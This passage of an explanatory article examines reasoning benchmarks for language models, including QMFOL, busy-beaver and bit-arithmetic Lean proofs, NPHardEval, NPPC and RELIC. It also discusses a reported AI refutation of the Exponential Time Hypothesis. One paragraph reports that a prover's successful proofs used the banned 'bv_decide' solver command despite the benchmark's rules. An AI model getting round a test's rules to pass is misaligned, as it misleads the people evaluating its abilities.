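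| Unknown | Everything is $A$ and $D$ | Everything is $C$ |

In the last row, everything must be $C$ or $E$, but the premises don't determine which.

This construction also keeps proofs short. Merging a chain of 20 rules takes 19 resolution steps. Using the supplied facts takes at most one more step per unit of width, so even the largest "True" problems, with depth and width 20, need no more than 39 steps.

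Those problems have 41 predicates before the generator adds distractors, which makes about 2.2 trillion possible descriptions. A program doesn't need to check them all, because each rule concerns one object at a time. To refute "every $A$ is $C$", it only needs to find one description that obeys the rules and facts and includes $A$ but not $C$. This is an ordinary satisfiability problem with 41 variables, so the basic QMFOL tasks are effectively propositional despite their quantifiers.

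The generator can also add up to 20 distractor rules. Some copy a real rule but replace one predicate with a new one. Others connect a predicate from the chain to up to four new predicates.

DeepSeek-V3.2, in its thinking mode, then turns the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, university life or mathematics. To check the wording, the same model translates the English back into logic, and Vampire works out the answer. If it differs from the answer set by the problem's construction, the generator tries the translation again, and eventually discards the problem if the answers still differ.

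Two translation errors could cancel out and pass this check. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no such case. This is limited evidence, because a sample of 50 would contain no faulty problems about one time in 22 even if 6 per cent of all problems were faulty.

### Results on QMFOL

The finished benchmark combines four depths and four widths (5, 10, 15 and 20 for each), three answers, five numbers of distractors and four topics. It has three problems for each of the 960 combinations, or 2,880 in total. Guessing would get about a third of them right.

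| Model | All | No distractors | 20 distractors | Answer is "True" | Answer is "False" | Answer is "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 90.9% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% |
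| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 76.2% | 87.7% | 66.1% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 76.7% | 50.3% | 70.9% | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

The top two models' accuracy hardly declined as depth and width increased, so the benchmark's limits on depth and width are too low to show where these models would start to fail. Gemini got only 28 problems wrong, so few that the hand-checked sample is too small to tell whether the errors were Gemini's mistakes or faults in the problems.

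GPT-5.4 without reasoning answered "Unknown" to 88 per cent of the problems where the right answer was "False", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 30 per cent. A model that can't find a proof may conclude that none exists. The three-way choice makes this error visible because "False" is right only if the premises rule the conclusion out.

Distractors had a large effect on the weaker models. To check whether longer prompts could explain this, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of irrelevant filler to the problems without distractors. Qwen3-32B scored 75.7 per cent with the filler, almost the same as without it, but only 50.3 per cent with 20 distractor rules, which added about as much text. The drop therefore came from the rules' related content rather than their length.

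The topic of a problem also affected some models' accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode scored 96.7 per cent on university problems but 77.9 per cent on mathematics problems with the same logical structures. In one mathematics problem, the premises include "every natural number is a multiple of 2", and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number, a number of the form $2^n - 1$. The intended answer is "Unknown", but the model reasoned that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "True".

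Zheng and colleagues count this as an error because the model used outside knowledge. But the problem is also partly at fault, because their own instructions require the meanings of different predicates to be independent, and "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" are not. The translation check can't detect this, because Vampire processes both phrases as symbols with no meaning. The gap between topics therefore partly measures how often the English added information that the formulas lack.

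### Turing machines with known answers

*Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from an undecidable family, using only cases small enough that mathematicians had already settled them. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Half of the benchmark is about Turing machines with one to four states. The machine starts on a tape filled with zeros. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under its head in a table. The table entry contains either a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt.

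The busy beaver number $BB(N)$ is the largest number of steps that any $N$-state machine takes before halting, counting only machines that do halt. No program can compute it for every $N$. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, because a machine still running after $BB(N)$ steps will never stop. But the first four values are known:

$$BB(1)=1,\quad BB(2)=6,\quad BB(3)=21,\quad BB(4)=107.$$

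Zhang and colleagues ran each machine for $BB(N)+1$ steps. Any machine that had not halted by then never would. They selected 50 machines of each size and stated in each problem whether the machine halts, so the model only had to prove the stated answer. The method cannot extend to much larger machines. They point out that Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, reduces to a busy beaver problem with 27 states.

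The bound on states also limits the length of a proof that a machine halts, since the proof can simply follow the machine for at most 107 steps. If a machine runs forever, simulation can show this only because someone has already proved the value of $BB(N)$. The model does not receive that theorem, so it has to find its own proof that the machine never stops, and the benchmark sets no limit on that proof's length.

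The number of states in a Turing machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove whether the machine halts. One two-state machine repeatedly reads a zero, writes a zero, moves left and stays in the same state. A person sees at once that it never halts. To prove this in Lean by induction, one can show that after $n$ steps the machine is in its first state on a blank tape. The more natural induction hypothesis, that the machine is still running after $n$ steps, is too weak because it does not specify the state or the symbol, and the machine would halt if it read a one in its first state. In a printed attempt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, tried the weaker hypothesis and got stuck.

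The same model succeeded on a four-state machine whose table contains no instruction to halt. The simple induction works there because every situation has a next step. Such machines are common. If the next state in each of the eight table entries is chosen at random from the four states and "halt", the chance that no entry contains "halt" is $(4/5)^8$, or about 17 per cent.

The table shows how many machines each model handled correctly in at least one of 16 attempts:

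| Model | 1 state | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671B) | 34 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |
| QwQ-32B | 26 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 98 (49.0%) |
| OpenAI o3 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 17 | 68 (34.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 55 (27.5%) |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 19 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 54 (27.0%) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 38 (19.0%) |

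Only the large DeepSeek prover's success rate declined steadily as the problems grew, and it still solved half of the four-state problems. Three other small provers solved nothing. In one case, Goedel-Prover proved an unrelated theorem about a sequence of numbers instead of one about the machine. This suggests that some of the zero scores came from failing to follow an unfamiliar prompt.

The comparison between models is also flawed because Zhang and colleagues ran the open models without random sampling, so 16 attempts should produce nearly the same proof each time. The OpenAI models ran at their default settings, where repeated attempts can differ. The open models' scores are therefore closer to single-attempt scores. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are little evidence of how current systems would perform.

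### Boolean-arithmetic identities

The other half of the benchmark is not undecidable at all. It consists of identities that mix ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits, for two 32-bit numbers $x$ and $y$. Programmers use such expressions to disguise what their code does. A simple one is

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \land y),$$

where the operations $\oplus$ and $\land$ apply to each pair of bits separately. The first term adds the bits without carrying, and the second adds the carries. With $x = 6$ and $y = 3$, the right side is $5 + 2 \times 2 = 9$.

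There are $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs, but for linear identities, which never multiply two expressions in $x$ and $y$ together, a program has to compare only four numbers on each side. It rewrites both sides as weighted sums of four non-overlapping parts:

| Part | Weight in $x$ | Weight in $y$ | Weight in $x+y$ | Weight in $(x \oplus y) + 2(x \land y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \land y$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
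| $x \land \neg y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\neg x \land y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\neg x \land \neg y$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two expressions are equal for all inputs exactly when all four weights match modulo $2^{32}$. Zhang and colleagues generated expressions equal to zero and moved some terms to the other side of the equation. For the linear identities, a program also wrote a complete Lean proof using a library of small lemmas, so each of these problems has a known proof in the language the models must use.

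The large DeepSeek prover solved 12 of 100 linear problems when it had the lemmas, none of 100 without them, and none of 40 nonlinear problems. The headline figure of 12 per cent is its score under the easiest condition. Overall, it solved 12 of 240. OpenAI's o4-mini solved two linear problems with the lemmas and four without.

Even the 12 successes are weak evidence of algebraic reasoning. The rules prohibit Lean commands that hand the problem to a SAT solver, but the printed successes use one, called `bv_decide`. In one success, the model stated 21 lemmas, used none, and let the solver finish the proof. The solver stops after ten seconds by default, so the score partly measures how many identities it can settle in that time. NDL0's limit of five cited formulas is meant to prevent much the same shortcut.

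Zhang and colleagues also split ten of the reference proofs into 356 single steps and asked models to choose the right lemma for each. OpenAI's o4-mini got 352 right (98.9 per cent), and the DeepSeek prover got 258. If a full proof were only a series of about 36 such choices, o4-mini would complete roughly two-thirds of the proofs, far more than it did. The single steps are easier because the model is told what the expression should look like afterwards. In a full proof, it has to decide that itself and write everything in Lean without an error.

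## Difficulty levels for NP-hard problems in NPHardEval and NPPC

A benchmark with a fixed size limit can't distinguish between models once they solve everything below the limit, as the two best models nearly did on QMFOL. Some designers sort their problems into levels of increasing size and can add larger problems as models improve. Two such benchmarks, NPHardEval and NPPC, use problems from NP-complete and NP-hard families. Every problem in NP can be translated efficiently into any NP-hard problem, whether or not the NP-hard problem is in NP. Both labels describe whole families, so they don't show how much reasoning a problem at a given level needs.

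### Nine tasks in three classes

Fan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *NPHardEval*, used complexity classes to measure reasoning. They chose three tasks from each of three classes:

| Class | Tasks |
|---|---|
| P (solvable in polynomial time) | Find a number's position in a list after sorting it; count the edits that turn one string into another; find the shortest path between two nodes |
| NP-complete | Decide whether a round trip of at most a given length visits every city; decide whether a given number of colours is enough for a graph; fill a knapsack |
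| NP-hard | Find the shortest round trip; find the fewest colours for a graph; schedule meetings |

Each task has ten levels with ten problems per level, which makes 900 problems in all. In the yes-or-no version of graph colouring, level 1 uses graphs with 6 nodes and about 6 edges. Each level after that adds one node and two edges, so level 10 has 15 nodes and about 24 edges. With three colours, 15 nodes can be coloured in about 14.3 million ways, few enough for a program to try them all.

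Programs generate the problems and check the answers. If a problem has only one right answer, the checker compares the model's answer with it; otherwise, it goes through the proposed solution step by step. Fan and colleagues planned to replace the problems every month so that models could not score well by memorising them.

The score gives more weight to higher levels. If $A_i$ is a model's accuracy at level $i$, its weighted accuracy is

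$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,A_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} i} = \frac{A_1 + 2A_2 + \dots + 10A_{10}}{55}.$$

A model that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it scores 15/55, or 27 per cent.

Twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, had an average weighted accuracy of 0.24 on the P tasks, 0.25 on the NP-complete tasks and 0.02 on the NP-hard tasks. Accuracy was about the same for P and NP-complete, the two classes that theorists most want to tell apart.

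The large drop occurs between closely related tasks. Suppose that all round trips have whole-number lengths up to 1,000. Ten questions of the form "is there a round trip of length at most $D$?" are then enough to find the shortest length, because each answer halves the range. Further questions about which roads can be removed without making the shortest trip longer identify the trip itself. In theory, then, finding the best trip is not much harder than answering the yes-or-no version. The form of the answer is a likelier reason for the drop, since a guess can get a yes-or-no question right but will rarely produce the best possible solution.

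The first version of *NPHardEval* (2023) describes the NP-hard tasks as "not reducible to NP-complete problems", which is misleading for the same reason. It also defines the knapsack task as finding the most valuable selection of items. By the standard applied to round trips and colourings, that task belongs in the NP-hard group.

### 3SAT from 5 to 80 variables

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced NPPC in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. NPPC covers 25 NP-complete problems, each with a generator that accepts any size and a program that checks solutions. They objected that NPHardEval's problem set is finite, that a model that can run code could solve its P tasks directly, and that no quick check can confirm that a round trip is the shortest.

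NPPC requires a solution rather than a yes-or-no answer, and its generators guarantee that one exists. In the travelling-salesman task, a program checks whether the trip visits each city exactly once and is no longer than a stated target. The levels range from 5 cities, with 12 possible round trips, to 40 cities, with about $10^{46}$.

For 3SAT, the number of clauses equals the number of variables at every level. Each model attempted 90 instances per level, and the scores below are averages that leave out extreme results.

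| Level | Variables and clauses | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 2 | 15 | 100% | 89% | 51% |
| 3 | 20 | 99% | 62% | 43% |
| 4 | 25 | 98% | 54% | 22% |
| 5 | 30 | 97% | 36% | 9% |
| 6 | 40 | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| 7 | 50 | 83% | 14% | 1% |
| 8 | 60 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| 9 | 70 | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 80 | 13% | 2% | 0% |

These formulas are far from the hard region for random 3-SAT, which lies at about 4.27 clauses per variable. At that ratio, 80 variables would need about 340 clauses instead of 80. A random formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses has nearly $3 \times 10^{19}$ solutions on average. A random guess would still almost always fail, because only about one assignment in 44,000 satisfies the formula, but a simple rule does much better.

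The rule is to find a variable that appears only with a negation or only without one, and to give it the value that makes all its clauses true. At one clause per variable, about 40 per cent of variables either qualify at the start or do not appear at all. Setting the qualifying variables satisfies roughly half of the clauses. Removing those clauses makes more variables qualify, and the process repeats. If the generator draws its clauses at random, this usually satisfies the whole formula without guessing.

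Solving the level 10 problems takes either long, accurate bookkeeping or the idea of using the rule, so R1's fall from 97 per cent at 30 variables to 13 per cent at 80 is not evidence that it reached the limits of a difficult search. R1's written reasoning on other NPPC problems contains guesses made after long effort, repeated observations, and attempts to adapt the solution of the example in the prompt. Yang and colleagues also found that, as problems grew, the stronger models used first more tokens and then fewer, much as Shojaee and colleagues had found with puzzles.

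### Setting levels by the models that fail

Yang and colleagues chose the sizes by hand, then adjusted the scale using model results so that success would be above 90 per cent at level 1 and below 10 per cent at level 10. They deny that this is circular, because the models' scores help to order and select the sizes but do not define what makes a problem hard. This is a reasonable defence of the ordering, but their headline finding, that NPPC reduces advanced models' success rates to below 10 per cent, depends largely on the sizes they chose for level 10.

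The finding also has exceptions. R1 solved 13 per cent of the largest 3SAT instances, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half of the level-10 problems in which the model must find a short string containing many given strings. The prompts for those string problems are over 50,000 tokens long.

Level numbers are not comparable across problems. In the bandwidth problem, a model arranges the nodes of a graph in a row so that linked nodes stay close together. Level 10 has only eight nodes, so a program can try all 40,320 orders almost instantly. Within a single problem, size does not always increase with level. In the set-splitting task, the number of elements falls from 100 at level 7 to 10 at level 8, while the number of constraints rises from 200 to 500.

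Token limits also distort some scores. Yang and colleagues capped the two models they ran on their own hardware at 7,500 tokens per answer, while R1 typically used 10,000 to 20,000 on the 3SAT instances it solved. One of the capped models, QwQ-32B, solved every instance with 15 variables but none with 30 or more, mainly because it ran out of tokens. With a higher limit, it might have solved instances several levels harder.

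All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before, so the table does not show where current models would fail.

### Grammar size and string length in RELIC

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also varies size, but connects it to a known amount of work. The task is to decide whether a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols, can produce a given string. Suppose $S$ becomes $A\,B$, $A$ becomes $C\,D$, $B$ becomes "sleeps", $C$ becomes "the" and $D$ becomes "cat". Starting from $S$, the grammar produces "the cat sleeps" but not "cat the sleeps".

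A standard algorithm works out which symbols can produce each stretch of the string, starting with single words. A string of length $\ell$ has about $\ell^2/2$ stretches. For each one, the algorithm tries up to $\ell - 1$ places to split it and checks the grammar's $G$ rules. The total work therefore grows in proportion to

$$G \cdot \ell^3.$$

For 10 rules and 5 words this product is 1,250, and for 500 rules and 50 words it is 62.5 million. The task is in P, but the larger instances take a lot of work.

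The benchmark has strings of 1 to 50 words and 200 random grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules that replace one symbol with two. A parser confirmed that the grammars could not produce the strings labelled "no". Petty and colleagues gave the two answers equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 59.2% |
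| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Three small open models | 48–49% |

Accuracy dropped most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model. With close to 500 of these rules, every model was at or below chance. The tests took place in April and May 2025, so they too are a poor guide to current models.

Theorists have studied this task closely, so Petty and colleagues could also predict how much reasoning a model should need. The number of written steps in a method that always works must grow in proportion to $G$ and at a rate between $\ell^{1.7}$ and $\ell^6$. At the lowest rate, a string ten times as long needs about 50 times as many steps. In practice, token use peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell.

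Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. As strings got longer, these models stopped trying to derive them from the rules and began to guess from features such as length. OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same pattern, and Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must have been guessing too. The theory alone doesn't prove this, because it concerns the hardest strings of each length, and a random wrong string may contain an obvious sign that it is wrong. But the near-chance accuracy on large problems makes their explanation plausible.

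NPPC's difficulty levels reflect where earlier models failed. RELIC has an independent estimate of how the work grows with size, so a researcher can compare a model's effort with what a sound method would need.

### Why a hard class can contain easy problems

Complexity class did not reliably predict which task was harder for models in RELIC and NPPC. In spring 2025, o3 did no better than chance on RELIC's largest grammars, although the task is in P. R1, an earlier model, solved 83 per cent of NPPC's 50-variable instances of 3SAT, which is NP-complete. The two tasks also differ in ways other than complexity class.

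Finding the shortest round trip through 5 cities takes far less work than sorting 1,000 numbers. There are only 12 possible trips, and adding up their lengths and comparing the totals takes 48 additions and 11 comparisons. The 1,000 numbers can come in 1,000! orders, and each comparison at best halves the possibilities, so any sorting method based on comparisons needs at least $\log_2(1000!)$ of them in the worst case.

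| Task | Class of the general problem | Additions and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trip, 5 cities | NP-hard | 59 |
| Shortest trip, 7 cities | NP-hard | 2,519 |
| Sort 1,000 numbers | P | at least 8,530 |
| Shortest trip, 8 cities | NP-hard | 20,159 |
| Shortest trip, 10 cities | NP-hard | 1,814,399 |

The figures for trips are based on trying every route, and better methods exist for larger maps. Complexity theory correctly predicts that the work for trips will eventually exceed the work for sorting, but not at what size. By this count it happens at eight cities, and a benchmark can have levels below and above that size.

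Inferring "deep reasoning" from "NP-hard" has a second weakness, because a problem can take a lot of work without needing a long sequence of dependent steps. The 12 trips can be added up in any order, or by 12 people at once, since no total depends on another. By contrast, following a chain of 1,000 if-then rules from the first fact to the last takes 1,000 steps in order. That problem is in P, but a model working this way must carry each conclusion forward correctly.

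A better reason to use NP-complete problems is that their solutions are easy to check at any size, and a designer can make large instances that defeat simple methods. The designer still has to show that the instances at each level defeat simple methods, and those at NPPC's 3SAT levels probably do not.

### Fixed caps and movable levels

Adjustable levels handle saturation better than a fixed cap. When models solve every 80-variable formula, NPPC can generate formulas with 160. ProofGrid's 300 proof-writing problems have no larger levels, so once models solve them, testing further would require building and checking a new set. New random instances also make it harder for a model to benefit from having seen the old ones in training.

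A fixed set of problems makes it simpler to compare models over time, because every model faces the same ones. Adding levels can make an overall score misleading. If NPHardEval gained five levels and kept its weighting, the score of a model that solved only the original ten levels would fall from 100 per cent to $55/120$, or 46 per cent, even though the model had not got worse.

One can avoid this by reporting the size at which a model starts to fail. On NPPC's 3SAT problems, accuracy drops below one half between 15 and 20 variables for GPT-4o, between 25 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between 60 and 70 for R1. Later figures would be comparable with these as long as the generator and token limit stayed the same.

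Answer length is less of a problem for NPPC than it was for the oversized puzzles in the Apple study, because a 3SAT solution needs only one value per variable. The reasoning before the answer can still exceed the token limit, as it did for QwQ-32B.

NPPC keeps answers short partly by leaving out every instance that has no solution, so a model never has to show that a formula is unsatisfiable or that no short enough trip exists. ProofGrid does test such proofs, but adjustable difficulty levels would work poorly there because resolution refutations in several of its problem families grow exponentially with problem size.

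### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which made it harder to defend a common assumption in papers about these benchmarks, that NP-complete problems are inherently exponential. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published another the next day and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, and both algorithms can count a formula's solutions as well as decide whether it has any.

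OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can keep a fixed exponential advantage over trying all $2^n$ assignments as clauses get longer.

The improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of variables $n$. The exponent in the running time is $n$ multiplied by a factor of $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring an unspecified constant, this factor is 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.66 for $2^{100}$ and 0.02 for $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The threshold of $2^{131071}$ that Szeider calculated applies to a refined version in the appendix of OpenAI's paper. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

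Yang and colleagues argue that giving models software tools would not defeat NPPC, because tools leave the "exponential worst-case complexity" of its problems unchanged. That description is no longer correct for 3SAT, although it is still true that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Even if both claims were true, tools would still help at the levels they tested, since a short program could solve most of the 3SAT instances with the rule described above.

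The result does not carry over to every NP-complete problem. According to Computational Complexity, it gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem or for subset sum, which asks whether some of a set of numbers add up to a target. Their best algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps, respectively. Translating either problem into 3SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

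Researchers had also used the two hypotheses to derive lower bounds for other problems, such as finding a large group of nodes in a graph that are all linked to one another (one of NPPC's 25 problems). These bounds could still be true, but they have lost their support, so benchmark designers can no longer cite them as a reason why a task must be hard.

No instance at any of these levels has become easier to solve. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning method that practical SAT solvers use. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP remains unknown.

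The resolution lower bounds of Haken and Urquhart still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. For large enough Tseitin formulas on expanders, the new algorithm takes fewer steps than the shortest resolution refutation contains, so it cannot just be searching for resolution proofs faster.
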